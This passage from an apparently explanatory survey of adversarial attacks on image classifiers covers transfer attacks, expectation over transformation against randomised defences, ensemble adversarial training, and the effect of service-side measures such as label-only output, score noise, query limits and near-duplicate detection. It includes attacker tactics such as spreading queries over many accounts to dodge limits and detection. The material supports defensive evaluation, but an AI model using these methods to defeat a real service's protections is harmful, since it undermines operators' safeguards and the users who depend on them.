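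Transfer attacks are especially sensitive to image preprocessing, because the attacker may not know which steps the target uses. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that many earlier experiments had skipped the resizing and cropping that deployed classifiers normally do. Restoring those steps weakened the attacks. Published transfer rates may therefore overstate how often the attacks succeed against a real service, even one with no deliberate defence.

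The attacker can prepare for this by applying preprocessing the target might use to the image during the search. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), this made attacks transfer better across systems that used different face detectors. When the attacker already had the right detector, it made attacks slightly worse but did not lower the success rate.

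### Randomised defences

A defence that randomly changes the image or the network gives a different gradient each time it runs. If PGD uses only one gradient per step, it may follow a path that works for only one random outcome. Athalye and colleagues use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from several runs at each step. Averaging tends to cancel the parts that depend on the random choices, so the attacker follows a direction that works for most outcomes.

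One defence that Athalye and colleagues broke resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros before classification. Its inventors had tested an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and said that attacking a much larger set would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the network made the error in all ten random trials.

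The usual warning signs can miss this type of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied parametric noise injection, which adds noise to a network and learns how strong the noise should be. The defence had passed all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks. Popovic and colleagues attacked adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255:

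| Network | 10-step PGD | 10-step PGD with 25 gradients averaged per step |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 50.9% | Not needed |
| With noise in the weights | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to add nearly 10 points of robust accuracy under ordinary PGD, but under an averaged attack the noisy network was over 6 points worse than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checks, though they note that it may still miss some cases.

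A score-based attacker can average too, but averaging 32 scores takes 32 times as many queries and reduces random error by a factor of about 5.7, the square root of 32. Alzantot and colleagues used averaging against total variance minimisation, a defence that drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. GenAttack averaged each population member's fitness over 32 queries and reached 70% success on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.15.

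The attack needed 5,888 fitness evaluations, or about 188,000 queries, on the defended network, compared with 804 on the undefended one. The attacker had to make the network output the chosen class three times in a row. The defence also cut accuracy on unmodified images from 80% to 40% unless the network was retrained.

Without enough averaging, NES reduced the accuracy of the benchmark's RSE network only from 86.1% to 79.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the network's random predictions, which make the estimated gradients unreliable. A white-box attack that averaged gradients reduced accuracy to 23.5%. A randomised defence can therefore be a serious obstacle to an attacker who can only query the model, even if it offers little protection against one who has the weights.

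### Ensemble adversarial training

In ensemble adversarial training, a network's training data includes adversarial images made on other, already trained networks. These images resemble the ones a transfer attacker would submit, so the method mainly defends against transfer attacks.

It worked well against a single surrogate. In their momentum paper, Dong and colleagues used images made on Inception v3, which fooled three defended networks only 7.8% to 15.2% of the time, far less often than undefended ones. They then attacked six surrogates at once, holding out one defended network each time. Here are the results beside those of GenAttack on one such network:

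| | MI-FGSM | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six surrogates, no queries | Scores, no surrogate |
| Goal | Untargeted | Targeted |
| L-infinity budget | 16/255, or 0.063 | 0.05 |
| Test set | 1,000 ImageNet images | 100 ImageNet images |
| Success rate | 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% on three networks | 95% on one network |
| Median queries, successful attacks | None | 21,966 |

GenAttack appears to have targeted the same defended version of Inception v3 that MI-FGSM fooled 40.3% of the time. It had a higher success rate despite a harder goal and a smaller perturbation budget, which is good evidence that access to scores matters a lot here. But GenAttack was tested on a small sample with a very high query limit. The defence roughly doubled the median number of queries, raising the cost of a typical successful attack to about $47 at the commercial price mentioned earlier.

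Two of the MI-FGSM attacker's six surrogates had been trained with the same defence as the target, so the attacker could look for changes that fool defended networks. A real attacker may not have such surrogates. Momentum again made a large difference, as attacks without it succeeded only 9.9% to 18.7% of the time with the same six surrogates.

The defended networks are still not hard to attack when the attacker has their weights. When a defended network was among the surrogates, the attack fooled the combined model over 99% of the time.

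### Networks trained against PGD

Adversarial training with PGD protects about half the images against every type of access in the benchmark. The white-box attack left 48.3% accuracy and NATTACK left 48.6%, so 20,000 queries were almost as effective as access to the weights. NES, which is also score-based, left 65.5%. For this network, the gap between the two score-based attacks was far larger than the gap between NATTACK and the white-box attack.

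Momentum did not improve transfer to the PGD-trained network. FGSM left 71.3% accuracy, I-FGSM 70.2%, MI-FGSM 70.4% and DIM 70.0%. On ImageNet, however, Dong and colleagues found that momentum and random resizing helped. They suggest that an iterated attack can overfit its surrogate more easily on ImageNet's much larger images, which leaves more overfitting for momentum to correct.

Athalye and colleagues reported a figure of 47% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, within about three points of the earlier PGD and AutoAttack results. Kim and colleagues also found little difference between those two attacks in their 2026 test, so PGD is still a reasonable guide to this type of defence.

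In the benchmark, TRADES, another form of adversarial training, was more accurate than the PGD-trained network under white-box attack at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. A claim that one defence is stronger than another may therefore hold only near the budget tested.

### What a service can withhold

The operator of an online classifier can also restrict what users see and how often they can ask. If the weights stay private, PGD can't run on the target at all. If they leak, none of the measures below affects it. For the other attacks, the likely effects are:

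| Measure | MI-FGSM, transferred | Bandits, untargeted | GenAttack, targeted | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return a few top scores | Untouched | Untouched | Stopped while the chosen class is unlisted | Untouched |
| Return only the label | Untouched | Stopped | Stopped | Untouched |
| Add noise to the scores | Untouched | Slowed, especially with small probes | Slowed | Untouched if the label stays the same |
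| Limit queries | Untouched | Slowed or stopped | Slowed or stopped | Affected most |
| Detect similar images | Nearly untouched | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

Services often return scores for only a few classes, according to *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025). Suya and colleagues note that Google's Cloud Vision service uses tens of thousands of labels, so a full list would be little use to ordinary customers. They also note that Clarifai, another image-recognition service, returns at most 200 labels.

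Returning scores for only the top few classes does not stop an untargeted Bandits attack. Bandits needs only the probability of the true class, which stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. GenAttack needs the score of the target class, which is usually missing at the start, so the attacker can't rank the population. They would have to start from an image of the target class, where its score is visible, and work back towards the original.

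An attacker who sees only labels, not scores, can still tell which side of a decision boundary an image is on. A label-only attack usually starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of the target class. The attacker moves this image towards the original for as long as its label still differs, then searches along the boundary for an even closer one.

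On the toy classifier, raising the first pixel by 0.30 gives the wrong label. By repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 0.30, the attacker finds that the label changes at 0.16. That is still over the budget of 0.10, so the attacker also has to change the other two pixels to reduce the change needed in the first. Published attacks do this with random walks, other random searches, or gradients estimated from the labels of many nearby images.

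Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that see the full scores succeed almost every time. But seeing only the top label's score may barely help an attacker. They adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks that see only the top class and its score. It clearly beat NES, the older attack for this setting, but SignFlip, which ignores the score, mostly did better than the adapted attack. An operator who already returns only the top class and its score therefore gains little by hiding the score too, at least against these targeted attacks.

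Label-only attacks also tend to stop close to the boundary, where a small disturbance can restore the correct label. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) found that reducing the bit depth, smoothing the image or compressing it defeated the Boundary attack, a label-only random walk, on every dataset tested. The results for SimBA, a score-based attack, are less clear, because the paper lists it among the attacks that preprocessing undoes but later says no defence reduced its success much.

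Random noise in the scores does the most harm to attacks that compare nearly identical images. Suppose a service adds an error of up to ±0.01 to the toy classifier's output. Moving the first pixel by 0.001 each way changes m by 0.01 in total, but the two errors can differ by up to 0.02, so the measured slope may have the wrong sign. Moving the pixel by 0.05 each way changes m by 0.5, so the same noise has little effect on the measured slope.

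Bandits can therefore resist some noise by using larger probes, although these measure the local gradient less accurately. GenAttack's candidates differ more, but its target probabilities start at perhaps 0.001, and noise of that size would make its ranking almost random. Either attacker can average repeated queries, but cutting the noise to a tenth takes a hundred times as many queries. The RSE results suggest that noise can be effective against NES, although RSE adds it inside the network, not to the scores. *How stealthy is stealthy?* describes a related method, the Small Noise Defense, which adds slight Gaussian noise to counter black-box attacks.

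**Query limits.** A query limit most delays the attacks that need the most queries. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day, Bandits would take about a day for an average successful attack on an undefended Inception v3. GenAttack would take a median of 11 days, or 22 on the network with ensemble adversarial training. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needs a median of 2.7 million queries, which would take more than seven years. An attacker with a hundred accounts could divide these times by a hundred.

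Good surrogates make such a limit much less useful. Hybrid-Square, which tries a transfer attack first, averaged 117 queries and would usually finish on the first day. Some attackers face no limit. Suya and colleagues give the example of an encrypted model running on the attacker's own hardware, where the attacker can't see the weights but can submit unlimited images.

**Detecting similar images.** Bandits and GenAttack both submit long runs of almost identical images. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, no two candidates for the same original can differ by more than 0.10 at any pixel, and the paired probes in Bandits differ by far less. An operator could store recent images, compare each new one with them, and block an account that submits too many near-copies.

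A transfer attacker submits a single finished image, so there is no series of similar queries to detect. Attackers who rely on repeated queries could spread them over many accounts, which would force the operator to compare images across all customers. Strict matching would also flag innocent users, such as someone submitting successive video frames. The published query counts for Bandits and GenAttack come from experiments without a detector, so they don't show how many queries either attack could make before an operator noticed.
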